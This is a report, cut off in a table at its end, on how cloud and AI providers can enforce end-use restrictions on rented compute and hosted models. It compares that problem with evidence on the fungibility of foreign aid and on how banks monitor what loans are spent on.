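# Enforcing End-Use Restrictions on AI Compute and Inference

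## What end-use restrictions on AI compute are and what a provider can see

An end-use restriction on AI compute is a contractual or legal limit on what a customer may do with rented computing power or an AI model run by another company. Cloud companies forbid customers to use their machines for fraud or to spread malware, and governments forbid cloud companies to serve sanctioned people and firms. A supplier's ability to enforce these restrictions depends first on what it can observe. A company that rents out bare machines observes far less than one that answers questions with a model on its own servers.

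Compute is the processing capacity of chips, which developers use to train AI models or to run them. A software firm that rents sixteen chips for a weekend to train a speech-recognition model is buying compute. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. The firm performs inference each time it uses the model to turn a caller's voice into text. The end use is the purpose the compute or inference ultimately serves, here booking dental appointments by telephone. The end user is whoever ultimately uses it, here a dental practice that may never have dealt with the owner of the chips. A clause in the rental contract that bars transcribing calls without the callers' consent is an end-use restriction. Rules can restrict the end use, the end user or both.

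### Three forms of supply

In the most basic form, chip rental, an infrastructure provider supplies machines or virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware), and customers install and run their own software. In managed training, the provider also operates the training software. The customer uploads a dataset, chooses some settings and gets a trained model back. Often the job is fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller and more specialised dataset. A hosted model runs entirely on the provider's machines, and customers send it requests, usually called prompts, and receive outputs.

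*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how cloud companies could help governments enforce AI rules. It finds that providers already collect a wide range of data on customers and their workloads (the computing tasks customers run) for billing, marketing, optimisation and legal compliance. At a minimum, a provider has billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is running. The analysis covers rented hardware but not pre-configured models, where the provider's position is quite different.

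| What the provider normally sees | Rented chips | Managed training or fine-tuning | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account details and any documents it asks for | The same | The same for the account holder; little about the account holder's own users |
| Payment | Card or bank details, invoices | The same | The same |
| Chips and hours | Exact figures for each account | Exact figures for each job | Its own chips; it counts requests and text for each account |
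| Network traffic | Volume, timing and addresses; contents usually encrypted | Mainly uploads of data and downloads of results | Full requests, which its systems decrypt in order to answer |
| Code | On its machines, but normally unread | Its own training software, plus any code the customer adds | Its own; the customer's application runs elsewhere |
| Data | On its machines, but normally unread | Open to its software; staff normally do not look | Only what the customer puts into a request |
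| Prompts and outputs | Hidden inside the customer's software | None during training, unless the dataset contains them | Open to its systems; storage and human review depend on the contract |

Much of the data that a provider of rented chips does not see is physically on its own premises. Customers can encrypt stored files and network traffic, and AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, makes them responsible for doing so where their content needs it. But chips ordinarily compute on unencrypted data, so an operator who controls the machine could in principle read its memory. Confidential computing removes that possibility by using hardware to shield data while a chip processes it. Without it, the barrier is mostly the provider's promise not to look. A provider also cannot see what happens outside its own cloud, as Microsoft (2025) acknowledged about software that customers run on their own servers.

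The provider of a hosted model must handle the customer's text, since the model must process a prompt to answer it. But the customer can negotiate how long the provider keeps the text and who may look at it.

### Where restrictions come from

Most restrictions reach a customer through an acceptable-use policy, the part of a provider's contract that lists forbidden uses. AWS (2021) prohibits six kinds of use in its general policy: illegal or fraudulent activity, violating the rights of others, promoting violence or terrorism, child sexual exploitation, breaking into or disrupting computer systems, and spam. Google Cloud's policy prohibits much the same things in nine entries, explicitly mentions phishing, pyramid schemes and non-consensual explicit imagery, and applies to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) has a longer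 list but no entry on training or running AI models, although the company specialises in renting out graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run. It mostly prohibits what a web-hosting company would, such as malware, denial-of-service attacks, open mail relays and unlawful drug sales.

End-use restrictions can also come from software licences. A developer who publishes a model for download can attach conditions to its use, and a customer who runs the model on rented chips owes compliance to that developer. AWS makes customers responsible for following the licence terms of any software they run. The developer cannot see the machines, which belong to a company that did not write the conditions.

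Providers often write legal restrictions into their contracts too. Under CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), customers declare that they are not on US sanctions lists or located in a sanctioned territory (Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea in the 2022 text). They also promise not to "sell, export, reexport, transfer, divert" the service unlawfully. Google Cloud bars uses that breach export control laws, work subject to the US regulations on arms exports, and the processing of health records covered by US privacy law unless the customer has signed a separate agreement. The customer's declaration makes a legal duty part of the contract but gives the provider no new way to check compliance.

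### Rights to inspect, suspend and terminate

AWS makes the firmest promise not to look at customers' content. In its Customer Agreement, it promises not to "access or use Your Content except as necessary to maintain or provide the Services" or to comply with the law. But in its acceptable-use policy, AWS reserves the right to investigate any suspected violation. It is not obvious from the two texts how far an investigator may go into a customer's files. If they conflict, the Customer Agreement prevails.

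The other two clouds, Google Cloud and CoreWeave, are more direct. In terms that predate an October 2025 revision, Google Cloud reserves the right to investigate potential violations, which may include "reviewing Customer Applications, Customer Data, or Projects". Google Cloud describes the October changes to its restrictions and suspension clauses as additions for Google Workspace, its office software, so the rules for computing services probably changed little. CoreWeave claims the widest power, stating that it may "access, read, preserve, and disclose any information" that it reasonably believes necessary to enforce its terms. It is also the most explicit that it need not use that power, as it "reserves the right, but has no obligation, to investigate" suspected violations of which it has actual knowledge.

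All three cloud providers present these as rights to investigate a suspicion, and none commits in these documents to routinely checking what runs on its rented machines. The suspicion must first come from something else, such as a complaint, a billing anomaly or a news report.

Contracts place few limits on a provider that has decided to act. AWS may suspend an account immediately on notice for a material breach, a security risk, or use that could expose AWS to liability. For prohibited content, AWS gives notice and allows two business days for removal. Google Cloud asks the customer to correct a violation and may suspend the service if the customer has not done so within 24 hours. It also reserves the right to suspend immediately for any breach of its list of restrictions, which includes violations of the acceptable-use policy, so customers cannot rely on the 24 hours. CoreWeave may suspend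 or terminate on its own good-faith judgement, even for an unintentional violation, and may block the customer's traffic.

Termination is even easier at AWS, which may end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, so it doesn't have to prove a breach. It may also terminate immediately if a breach cannot be remedied. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, Google Cloud added a similar power in September 2026 for material breaches that it reasonably judges cannot be remedied.

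Model developers routinely inspect more. Google develops the Gemini models and sells other developers' models through its cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, automated classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) screen use of its generative AI services. When they detect suspicious activity, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them and ask the customer for an explanation. Customers who do not address the problem, or whose abuse is severe or repeated, risk suspension or termination.

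Anthropic's own commercial terms govern the use of its Claude models on Google's platform. For Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, which Google designates "Advanced AI", Google Cloud logs every prompt and response, suspicious or not, and keeps them for up to 30 days. To use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 there, a customer must also agree to share this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Google does not encrypt the logs with keys that the customer controls, so the customer cannot block reviewers from reading them.

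The published terms are incomplete, especially for the largest customers. Customers who buy under a negotiated Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default from the ordinary prompt logging, and others may apply for an exemption. Any offline agreement that a customer has signed for the same services also overrides the terms in Google Cloud (2026). One CoreWeave customer contract filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, apparently with Meta, includes its own acceptable-use policy as an exhibit. The customers with enough compute to do the most damage are also the most likely to have negotiated what the provider may inspect.

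### Four kinds of restriction

Restrictions can constrain who uses the resource, how much they use, what computation they run, or what purpose it serves. Each of these is generally harder for a provider to observe than the one before.

Sanctions declarations and resale bans both restrict who the customer can be. A provider can check this by asking for documents and comparing them with public lists. Heim and colleagues think identity verification is likely to be feasible if the process is rigorous and concentrates on customers with large amounts of compute. Providers ordinarily start with less information. AWS requires a valid email address and a valid form of payment to open an account. CoreWeave charges invoices under $20,000 to a credit card and requires a bank transfer for larger ones, which leaves a better record of the payer.

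Limits on quantity are easier to enforce when they apply to a single account, because the provider meters its own machines. Heim and colleagues accordingly rate the measurement of compute as feasible with fewer reservations than identity checks. Limits on a customer's total use are harder to enforce, because they also depend on identity. Google Cloud, for example, forbids customers to create several accounts that act as one to get around usage limits, and to enforce this it must know which accounts belong together. A customer can also spread its work over several providers, each of which sees only a share. Heim and colleagues expect developers to try this, and argue for standard reporting across providers.

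Enforcing a rule about the kind of computation a customer runs, such as Google Cloud's and CoreWeave's bans on cryptocurrency mining without written permission, takes more evidence than the amount of compute used. The bill for a month of chip-hours (one chip rented for one hour) is the same whether the customer trained one very large model, which a regulator might want to know about, or several small ones, which it might not. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that providers could probably recognise large-scale AI training and inference from data they already hold. They thought a provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data to establish finer details, such as what kind of data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

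Purpose is the hardest for a provider to detect, because it may not affect the computation. A model that predicts how proteins fold performs the same calculations for a vaccine laboratory as for someone designing a toxin. Yet most entries in the acceptable-use policies prohibit purposes, such as fraud, incitement and violating other people's rights. Even a provider that read every file on a rented server would often have to infer the purpose from who the customer is and what it does elsewhere.

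Providers of hosted models can see more of a customer's purpose, since people tend to reveal in a prompt what they want. A request for a phishing email makes the purpose fairly clear, but a request to translate a list of chemical suppliers does not, and the provider cannot see how the translation is later used. Even complete visibility into rented machines would not be enough to enforce the restrictions, because a customer can run permitted work on them and move the forbidden work to its own machines, which is known as substitution.

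## Why the use of a fungible resource is hard to control

An end-use restriction can fail in three ways. The provider may not see what the customer is doing. It may see the activity but be unable to tell whether the purpose is forbidden. Or the customer may use substitution, running only permitted work on the rented machines to free other machines for the forbidden work.

Compute is especially prone to these problems because it is fungible, meaning that its units are interchangeable and none has a fixed purpose. A lender who finances a dialysis machine knows roughly what the borrower will do with it because the machine has only one use, but a chip-hour, like a dollar, can be used for almost any project.

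### Hidden use and ambiguous purpose

Hidden use is most serious when the resource leaves the supplier's possession, as exported chips do. US licences to sell Nvidia's H200 AI chip to China require the licensee to document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that the intended use is very hard to verify inside China, because buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can conceal who benefits. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calls verification nearly impossible once the chips have arrived.

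Those judgements concern hardware in a foreign jurisdiction. A company that rents out chips has more control, because it keeps the machines and can cut the customer off, but it usually does not know what the customer is computing. Workload classification, which infers the kind of computation from metering, traffic or hardware signals, could provide some of that information. However, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists classifying workloads, verifying them and enforcing limits on compute use as unsolved technical problems.

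The provider of a hosted model sees much more, and its difficulty is more often that requests are ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a programme for security professionals, gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example. A software team might send this request to repair its product, and an intruder might send it after stealing the code. The model does the same work for both, but they differ in whether they have a right to test the system. OpenAI therefore limits the programme to systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. The provider can ask for evidence of that permission but cannot find it in the prompt. A strict filter also turns away defenders along with attackers, and OpenAI acknowledges that past restrictions have hindered good-faith work.

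Customers can be as hard to classify as requests. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites a dataset in which nearly three-quarters of the firms that had won more than one AI-related contract from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. IAPS points to dozens of military tenders for tools that use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. If a firm trains a general-purpose model for ordinary customers and later sells it to an army, the same computation has served both kinds of customer.

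### Substitution

Substitution requires neither concealment nor ambiguity. Suppose a firm owns 1,000 chips and, in a given period, has enough permitted work to occupy 800 of them and enough forbidden work to occupy 600. If it does the permitted work first, 200 chips are left for forbidden work, and the forbidden work that would have occupied another 400 goes undone.

The firm now rents 400 chips under a contract that allows only permitted work. It complies fully, and moves half of its permitted work to the rented chips. Its own chips now do 400 units of permitted work and 600 of forbidden work, triple the previous amount of forbidden work. A provider that could see everything done on the rented chips would find no violation.

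The increase in forbidden work, measured in chips, equals the smallest of three numbers: the chips rented (400), the firm's own chips that previously ran permitted work (800), and the chips needed for the forbidden work it had no room for (400). Renting 600 chips would produce the same increase, because the firm would run out of forbidden work and leave 200 of its own chips idle.

The effect of the rental depends on which work the firm does first. A firm with the opposite priorities would have run all 600 units of forbidden work from the start and left 400 units of permitted work undone. If that firm rents 400 chips, the rental adds 400 units of permitted work and no forbidden work. Both firms then have the same chips doing the same jobs. Even an inspector with access to every machine in both firms could not tell how much forbidden work the rental had caused, because that depends on what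 each firm would have done without the rental.

### When substitution fails

A customer with no other compute cannot use rented chips to free up capacity elsewhere for forbidden work. If a start-up rents all its chips from one provider, any forbidden work must run on those chips, where it breaks the contract and the provider has some chance of noticing. But the provider cannot tell from its own records whether a customer is in this position, because the customer may also rent chips from a competitor.

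Substitution can also free only the chips that the firm would otherwise have used for permitted work. If the firm rents more chips than that work can fill, it can leave the surplus idle, use it for new permitted projects that free no other chips, or breach the contract by using it for forbidden work.

The third limit is the size of the connected cluster. The chips that train a large model must constantly exchange intermediate results over very fast links, so a firm with 1,000 chips in its own hall and 400 rented ones across the country cannot use them as a single 1,400-chip cluster. Moving permitted work elsewhere does not help if the forbidden job needs 1,500 linked chips. For a job that fits in the firm's hall, however, the need for linked chips makes substitution more useful. In the worked example, a forbidden job that needed 600 linked chips at once could not run on the 200 that were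 free, but it can run once the firm moves permitted work to the 400 rented chips.

These limits also apply to hosted models. A customer can send permitted requests to the provider's model and run forbidden ones on a downloaded model, but only if the downloaded model is good enough for the forbidden task.

The table applies these limits to four firms, all of which do their permitted work first. Each figure is the number of chips doing forbidden work.

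| Firm | No rental | Rental, restriction obeyed | Rental, no restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 1,000 chips; 800 units of permitted and 600 of forbidden work; rents 400 | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Owns none; the same work; rents 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Owns 1,000; 100 units of permitted and 1,500 of forbidden work; rents 400 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Owns 1,000; 800 units of permitted work and one forbidden job that needs 1,500 linked chips; rents 1,500 linked chips | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |

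### Evidence from foreign aid

Economists have studied the same problem in foreign aid for decades. Donors often earmark money for purposes such as schools or roads, and they worry that the recipient will cut its own spending there and use the savings elsewhere. *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?* (Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop, 1998) notes that aid for a project the government would have undertaken anyway really finances something else.

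In the same year Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, estimated how much of this goes on. They used annual data for 1971 to 1990 from 14 developing countries and compared the cheap loans that each government received for a sector with its total spending in that sector. Suppose a government normally puts 10 cents of every additional dollar into transport. If a transport loan is fully fungible, the government treats it like any other income, and transport spending rises by only 10 cents per dollar lent. If the loan is not fungible at all, transport spending rises by the full dollar. In general, the rise per dollar is

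(1 − φ) + βφ

where φ is the fungible share of the loan and β is the share of an ordinary additional dollar that goes to the sector. For transport and communication, the estimated rise was 92 cents and β was 0.10, so φ was 0.08 divided by 0.90, or about 0.09. Nearly all of the money stayed where the lenders wanted it.

Other sectors looked very different, with φ estimated at 0.65 for energy and 1.08 for agriculture. The agriculture estimate means that, allowing for sampling error, governments moved the equivalent of the whole agricultural loan elsewhere. For education and health, the same method gave estimates too imprecise to rule out anything from no fungibility to complete fungibility. The article's summary nevertheless lists education among the fungible sectors, based on one of four estimates, which used a different statistical method and data on public investment only.

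The study found no support for the fear that aid was paying for armies, but this is weak reassurance. It estimated that each dollar of transport loans added 36 cents to defence spending, with a margin of error that included zero. The data also left out grants, because figures by sector could not be obtained. If grants tended to go to the same sectors as loans, the method would attribute to the loans spending that the grants had paid for, and so understate fungibility.

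Feyzioglu and colleagues were unsure why transport was different but suggested two reasons. Transport lenders often required the government to pay a significant part of the cost. Transport projects are also lumpy: a government cannot easily trim a bridge by a few per cent, as it might a school budget. Both reasons have counterparts in compute. A large training run is lumpy too, and a customer that could not have assembled the cluster alone frees little of its own capacity by renting one.

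Later researchers have mostly argued over measurement. *Aid and Government Fiscal Behavior* (Morrissey 2015) reviews a study by Lu and colleagues of health aid to 111 countries, which concluded that governments cut their own health spending when the aid arrived. But Lu and colleagues had to estimate about 40 per cent of the figures for that spending because the data were missing. They also included projects that donors ran themselves, outside the government's budget. If a government spends $100 million on health and a donor separately spends $20 million on clinics, an analyst who assumes that the $100 million includes the aid will subtract it and mistakenly conclude that the government cut its own spending to $80 million.

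Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, separated the two kinds of aid for health and education. Technical cooperation, meaning expertise and services that mostly bypass the government's budget, displaced little or none of the government's own spending. Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon (2013), in *The fungibility of health aid*, defended the earlier finding. They added 23 countries and four years of data, used two methods that allowed for the accounting problem, and still found that health aid paid to governments was significantly fungible.

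The two results are easier to reconcile than the tone of the exchange suggests, because Van de Sijpe's firmest result concerns services that donors deliver, while Dieleman and colleagues' concerns money that governments receive. Morrissey describes Van de Sijpe's estimates for aid that does pass through the budget as very imprecise, so they do not rule out the fungibility that Dieleman and colleagues found.

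All of these studies compare countries that differ in many ways besides aid, and donors often choose places where governments already spend little. Jablonski, Seim and Ahlback avoided this problem with an experiment in Malawi, described in *An experiment on foreign aid and public spending changed our thinking* (2020). They asked 460 members of parliament and local councillors to allocate real education supplies among schools in their areas, after telling a randomly chosen group of them which schools already had foreign aid projects. Politicians who learned of a project at a school were 22 to 29 per cent less likely to give that school anything. Informed politicians did not favour their supporters or relatives any more than uninformed ones did, and in interviews many said they wanted to help schools that donors had missed.

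This is the cleanest evidence that earmarked resources free up other resources, and the effect was well below complete substitution. But the politicians could only move supplies from one school to another, so the experiment could not measure how readily they would have moved money from schools to something a donor would reject.

Morrissey concludes from the literature that economists have overstated fungibility, and that it does not appear to make aid less effective where it occurs. A study he cites, by Pettersson, estimated that on average two-thirds of aid for social sectors in 57 countries ended up outside them, yet found no link between fungibility and worse results for growth or welfare. The finding about effectiveness should not reassure a compute provider. Aid can remain effective because the money it frees may go to another school or road that people need, whereas end-use restrictions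 exist because the supplier or the government objects to some possible uses of the freed capacity.

The aid figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in compute. The effect may be smaller because a customer pays for rented chips and has less left to spend on others, whereas a grant makes the recipient richer. The rental makes little difference if chips are plentiful, since the customer could have obtained the same capacity elsewhere. But when chips are scarce or the provider subsidises them, renting lets the customer do more computing than it otherwise could. The effect may also be larger than in aid, because a firm can move many computing jobs to other machines within hours, while a government usually needs a budget round to reallocate money and must overcome the ministries that stand to lose it. The aid research does establish that fungibility varies enormously with the form of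 the resource and the conditions attached to it, from almost none for transport loans to complete for agricultural ones.

### What a restriction can still achieve

In the worked example, the forbidden work tripled even though the provider obtained perfect compliance. End-use restrictions can still be useful, because a supplier can have three different aims in imposing them, and substitution defeats only one of those aims.

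One aim a provider can have is to keep its own resource out of a forbidden use. The restriction in the example achieved this completely, since no rented chip did forbidden work. This aim can be worth having even if it changes nothing elsewhere. A cloud company may object to running a fraud operation on its machines, just as a landlord may object to a drug laboratory in the basement even if the tenant would set it up somewhere else. The company also has practical reasons to object, since a customer that sends spam or attacks other networks from rented machines can get the provider's IP addresses blocked and disrupt service for other customers.

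A more ambitious aim is to reduce the total amount of forbidden work in the world, and this is the aim that substitution threatens. For the first firm in the table, the total is 600 units even if it obeys the restriction, the same as under an unrestricted rental. Only refusing to supply the firm would hold the total at 200, and only if no other company took the order. For the other three firms, the restriction prevents 200, 300 and 1,500 units that an unrestricted rental would have allowed. But for the third firm, a restricted rental still adds 100 units compared with no rental. That increase would matter to a regulator deciding whether to permit the rental, while a provider deciding what to write in the contract would look at the 300 units the restriction prevents.

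Restrictions therefore reduce the total compute used for a prohibited purpose most when customers have little compute of their own or want something they cannot assemble elsewhere. They have the least effect on a customer with a large fleet and plenty of ordinary work, because it can move that work to the restricted compute and use its own chips for the prohibited purpose. Governments worried about military AI are likely to have this kind of customer in mind.

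A supplier could try to close the gap by setting conditions on everything the customer runs, including on its own chips. Feyzioglu and colleagues similarly recommend linking aid to the recipient's whole spending programme instead of to single projects. They also explain that donors find it hard to police a recipient's overall spending. A government's income fluctuates, so its past budgets are a poor guide to what it would have spent. Several donors may each see only a part, and some aid never passes through the budget. A compute provider faces much the same difficulties with a customer whose workload changes monthly, who rents from several companies and whose own data centre has no outside meter.

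Banning an end user altogether avoids the problem. If a provider may not serve a sanctioned firm at all, that firm has no permitted work to move onto the provider's machines. But the provider also loses all the firm's harmless business, and the ban works only if the provider knows whom it is really serving.

A supplier may also want only to avoid liability, in which case it needs to satisfy whatever test the law or the contract sets. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), US policy in January 2026 required exporters of H200-class chips to China to certify, among other things, that the chips would not serve military, intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes. This certification covers only the exported chips, so it would remain true even if the buyer used them only for civilian work and moved its military work to other processors.

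Liability can still improve enforcement, because the threat of a penalty gives a supplier a reason to check customers it would otherwise accept. How much it helps depends on the legal test. A supplier that is liable only for breaches it knew about has a reason to look less closely. If it is also liable for breaches that reasonable checks would have found, it has a reason to make those checks, but still no reason to ask what the customer is running on other machines.

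## How lenders monitor what loans are spent on

Banks often lend for a stated purpose, such as building a warehouse or stocking a shop, and have long checked whether borrowers keep to it. Money, like compute, is fungible, so lenders also have to deal with hidden use and substitution. They do so by asking what the loan is for, choosing how to pay it out, collecting evidence of the spending, and penalising borrowers who break the terms.

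### The purpose statement

Borrowers can misstate what a loan is for, so a stated purpose is weak evidence unless the lender has to question it. US law sets out that duty for loans secured by shares. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, caps how much people may borrow against shares to buy shares, because it wants to prevent excessive credit in the stock market. The cap, known as Regulation U, appears in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, as *Credit by Banks and Persons Other Than Brokers or Dealers* (1998).

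The cap applies only to loans that are both secured by shares and meant for buying or holding them. If the cap is half the shares' market value, an investor who pledges $1 million of shares may borrow $700,000 to build a house, if the bank is willing, but only $500,000 to buy more shares. Some investors will therefore be tempted to lie about the loan's purpose. For any loan above $100,000 secured by shares, the bank must obtain a signed statement of purpose, and a bank officer must accept it "in good faith".

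To meet the good-faith requirement, even a bank that honestly believes the statement must investigate if it has information that would make a prudent person doubt it. The Federal Reserve Board's rulings, collected in the eCFR's *Interpretations*, describe several warning signs, such as a stockbroker being about to receive the money or the borrower pledging shares soon after taking out an unsecured loan. The Board expects special diligence when the bank does not know the borrower personally. It allowed one lender to accept statements by post, but that lender also asked about recent share purchases, debts and income, and telephoned every borrower whose loan exceeded the cap.

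The Board has also ruled on schemes that relied on substitution. AT&T let employees buy its shares through pay deductions over 24 months, up to about three-quarters of a year's base pay. Many employees could not save that much, so a bank proposed to lend them money for living expenses, secured by AT&T shares they already owned. Each month's loan would equal that month's deduction, so an employee on $20,000 a year could put $625 a month into shares and borrow $625 for rent and food. After two years, the employee would own new shares that had cost $15,000 and owe the bank about the same amount. The loans would have paid only for living expenses, but the Board ruled that their real purpose was to buy shares, so it applied the cap.

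The Board reached the same conclusion about a company that planned to spend its customers' payments on mutual fund shares, pledge the shares to a bank, and borrow 70 per cent of their value to replace the working capital. The company then offered to keep the customers' payments in a deposit account for a year before buying the shares. The Board held that the delay made no difference, because over time the same amounts would still go into the shares.

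A legal definition of purpose can therefore cover substitution, as Regulation U does by applying to any loan whose "immediate, incidental, or ultimate" purpose is to buy or hold shares. But the Board had unusually good evidence in these two cases, because both schemes were still proposals and it could see how closely the loans would match the share purchases. A bank has much less evidence if the borrower buys shares elsewhere without telling it. The Board also left loans that are not secured by shares outside the cap, which it said was to keep the rule simple.

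### Paying the supplier, or paying in stages

A lender can also pay the borrower's suppliers directly. China's banking regulator made this the standard method for large business loans in rules issued in 2009 and 2010 and revised in 2024. Above certain amounts, the bank must use "entrusted payment," in which the borrower produces a contract or invoice and the bank pays the seller or contractor. For smaller amounts, the borrower may receive the money and pay its suppliers itself, but it must report the payments so that the bank can check them against account records and receipts.

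Direct payment stops the borrower from pocketing the loan. It works less well if the supplier colludes with the borrower by invoicing for goods it never delivers and passing the money back. It also does nothing about substitution, since the bank may be paying a bill that the borrower would have paid anyway. Some lenders go further and provide credit in kind, as Fafchamps, McKenzie and colleagues note, so a tailor might receive a sewing machine instead of the money to buy one.

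The way a loan is paid out can affect how it is spent, even when nobody checks the spending. Riley (2022) compared loans paid in cash with loans paid into a digital account in an experiment with 3,000 women in Uganda who had taken out small business loans. After eight months, the women whose loans went into digital accounts had 11 per cent more business capital and 15 per cent higher profits. The effect was greatest among women who had been under pressure to share money within their household. The account probably helped these women spend the loan as they already wanted to, which is easier than stopping a borrower who intends to misuse it.

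Construction lenders often pay out a loan in instalments, called draws, which the builder requests as work proceeds. Before each payment, the lender can send an inspector to check what has been built. This limits how much a builder can divert before the lender notices.

### Certificates, inspections and audits

Once a lender has paid out a loan, most of the evidence about how the money was spent comes from the borrower. To address this, the Reserve Bank of India's *Treatment of Wilful Defaulters and Large Defaulters* directions (2025) require commercial banks to monitor the end use of loans closely and obtain certificates in which borrowers confirm that they spent the money as agreed. If a certificate is false, the bank must consider legal action, including criminal proceedings.

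Each bank must also include monitoring measures in its loan policy. The Reserve Bank suggests examining quarterly reports and balance sheets, visiting the borrower's premises, inspecting the assets pledged as security, and auditing stock. It also suggests examining the borrower's books and some of its accounts with other lenders, which may reveal spending that never passed through the bank's own accounts.

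For large projects, banks should get certificates from chartered accountants, but the Reserve Bank warns them not to depend on these alone. A company's ordinary auditor checks whether its accounts are accurate, not whether a particular loan paid for particular machines. A bank that wants the auditor to certify that the borrower has not misused the loan must commission this separately, under a clause in the loan agreement, or hire its own auditor. For short-term and unsecured loans, where monitoring is weak, the Reserve Bank advises banks to lend, as far as possible, only to borrowers whose integrity is "above board".

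The Reserve Bank distinguishes two kinds of misuse. "Siphoning" means spending the loan on something unrelated to the borrower's operations, for example when a textile firm's owner uses it to pay for a family wedding. "Diversion" covers six kinds of event, only two of which depend on what the borrower bought: spending short-term working capital on long-term purposes, and creating assets other than those the loan was meant for.

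The other four are easier to prove because they depend on where the money went, and the bank does not have to find out what it finally bought. A borrower diverts funds if, without approval, it passes them to a subsidiary or another entity or invests them in another company. It also diverts funds if it routes them through an outside lender without written permission, or if it has spent less than it drew and cannot account for the difference.

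### Penalties and the right to be heard

Loan contracts commonly treat misuse of the money as a default, so a lender that discovers it can usually demand immediate repayment of the whole debt. India adds a public penalty by listing "wilful defaulters". To be listed, a borrower must owe at least 2.5 million rupees and have missed a payment. The borrower must also have diverted or siphoned the money, been able to pay, or met one of the Reserve Bank's other conditions. A borrower who diverts the entire loan but repays on time therefore does not qualify.

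Every month, banks send the names of wilful defaulters to credit information companies, which collect borrowers' records and share them with lenders. No bank may give new credit to anyone on the list or to businesses associated with them. The ban continues for a year after the name comes off the list, or five years for loans to start a new venture. Banks must check the names of a company's directors against the list before lending, and must write into every loan agreement that the borrower will not appoint a listed person to its board. Banks may also bring criminal proceedings against defaulters, and each bank must have a policy on when to publish defaulters' photographs.

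A bank must follow a two-stage procedure before listing anyone. A committee of senior officials examines the evidence and sends the borrower a notice with all the material it relies on. The borrower has 21 days to reply. If the committee still believes the default was wilful, it sends a written proposal to a second committee with entirely different members. The borrower then has 15 days to respond in writing and may ask for a hearing in person, though without a lawyer. The second committee must give reasons for its decision.

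The standard of proof is also demanding. The default must be "intentional, deliberate, calculated", and the bank must consider the borrower's track record instead of relying on isolated incidents. Independent directors are exempt unless they consented to the default or knew about it and did not object. A mistaken listing could shut a company out of the banking system, which justifies this much procedure for a decision a bank makes internally.

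### What borrowers admit

Many of these controls depend on what borrowers report, and borrowers have good reason to hide forbidden spending. *List Randomization for Sensitive Behavior* (Karlan and Zinman, 2012) measured how much they hide by comparing answers to direct questions with results from a method that conceals each person's answer.

Researchers surveyed 1,650 clients of Arariwa, a lender in Peru that gives small loans for business purposes. Surveyors with no connection to the lender first asked which needs each loan had covered. They then showed clients a list of statements and asked only how many were true. One randomly chosen group saw three statements: that they had used part of the loan to buy merchandise, used part of it to buy equipment, and shared it with someone else. A second group saw the same three, plus a statement that they had spent at least a quarter of the loan on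 household items. Clients ticked the true statements on a clipboard, counted them, wiped off the ticks and reported the total.

A client in the second group who answers "two" does not reveal whether the household statement is one of them. Because clients were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with about the same number of the first three statements on average. The difference between the groups' averages therefore estimates the share of clients for whom the household statement is true. The average was 1.21 in the first group and 1.53 in the second, so about 31 per cent of clients had spent at least a quarter of their loan on household items. Only 7.7 per cent had mentioned such spending when asked directly. Karlan and Zinman used longer lists to estimate other kinds of spending, and found 23 per cent for medical costs and 33 per cent for education, compared with 2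 and 7 per cent from direct questions.

Some of that gap may be due to memory. The direct question was open-ended, while the list named particular kinds of spending, which could have reminded people of them. The second part of the study, in the Philippines, used identical wording for both methods. Only 2.6 per cent of applicants told the bank that they would spend 5,000 pesos or more of the loan on a single household purchase. When independent surveyors asked directly, about two weeks after the loan, 10.6 per cent said they had done so. The list method put the figure at 22.8 per cent.

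The list method produces imprecise estimates. The margin of error on the 22.8 per cent was about 16 percentage points either way. Anonymity can also fail, since someone who says that every statement is true has admitted to the sensitive one. For a lender, the greatest drawback is that the method estimates how common misuse is without identifying who is responsible. A compute provider could use it to estimate how many customers break a rule, but not to decide whose access to cut off.

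### What the loans changed

Even a borrower's honest answer about how they spent a loan may not show what the loan achieved. *Follow the money not the cash* (Karlan, Osman and Zinman, 2016) tested this by comparing borrowers with similar people whom the bank had turned down at random. Their 2013 working paper, *Follow the Money*, describes the experiment in detail.

The study involved 1,661 applicants with borderline credit scores at two Philippine banks, which made small business loans for three to six months at about 60 per cent annual interest. The banks' software approved 90 per cent of these applicants at random and rejected the rest. The researchers asked the approved group the same questions as in the earlier Philippine study, which had drawn on the same research project. The table shows the percentage in each study who reported each of the two kinds of non-business spending.

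| How borrowers were asked | Household purchase of 5,000 pesos or more: Karlan and Zinman | Same: Karlan and colleagues | Repaying 2,500 pesos or more of other debt: Karlan and Zinman | Same: Karlan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the bank, on the application | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| By the bank, at the first repayment | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| By an independent surveyor, directly | 10.6 | 5.5 | 18.8 | 7.7 |
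| By an independent surveyor, with the list method | 22.8 | 11.5 | 34.0 | 19.1 |

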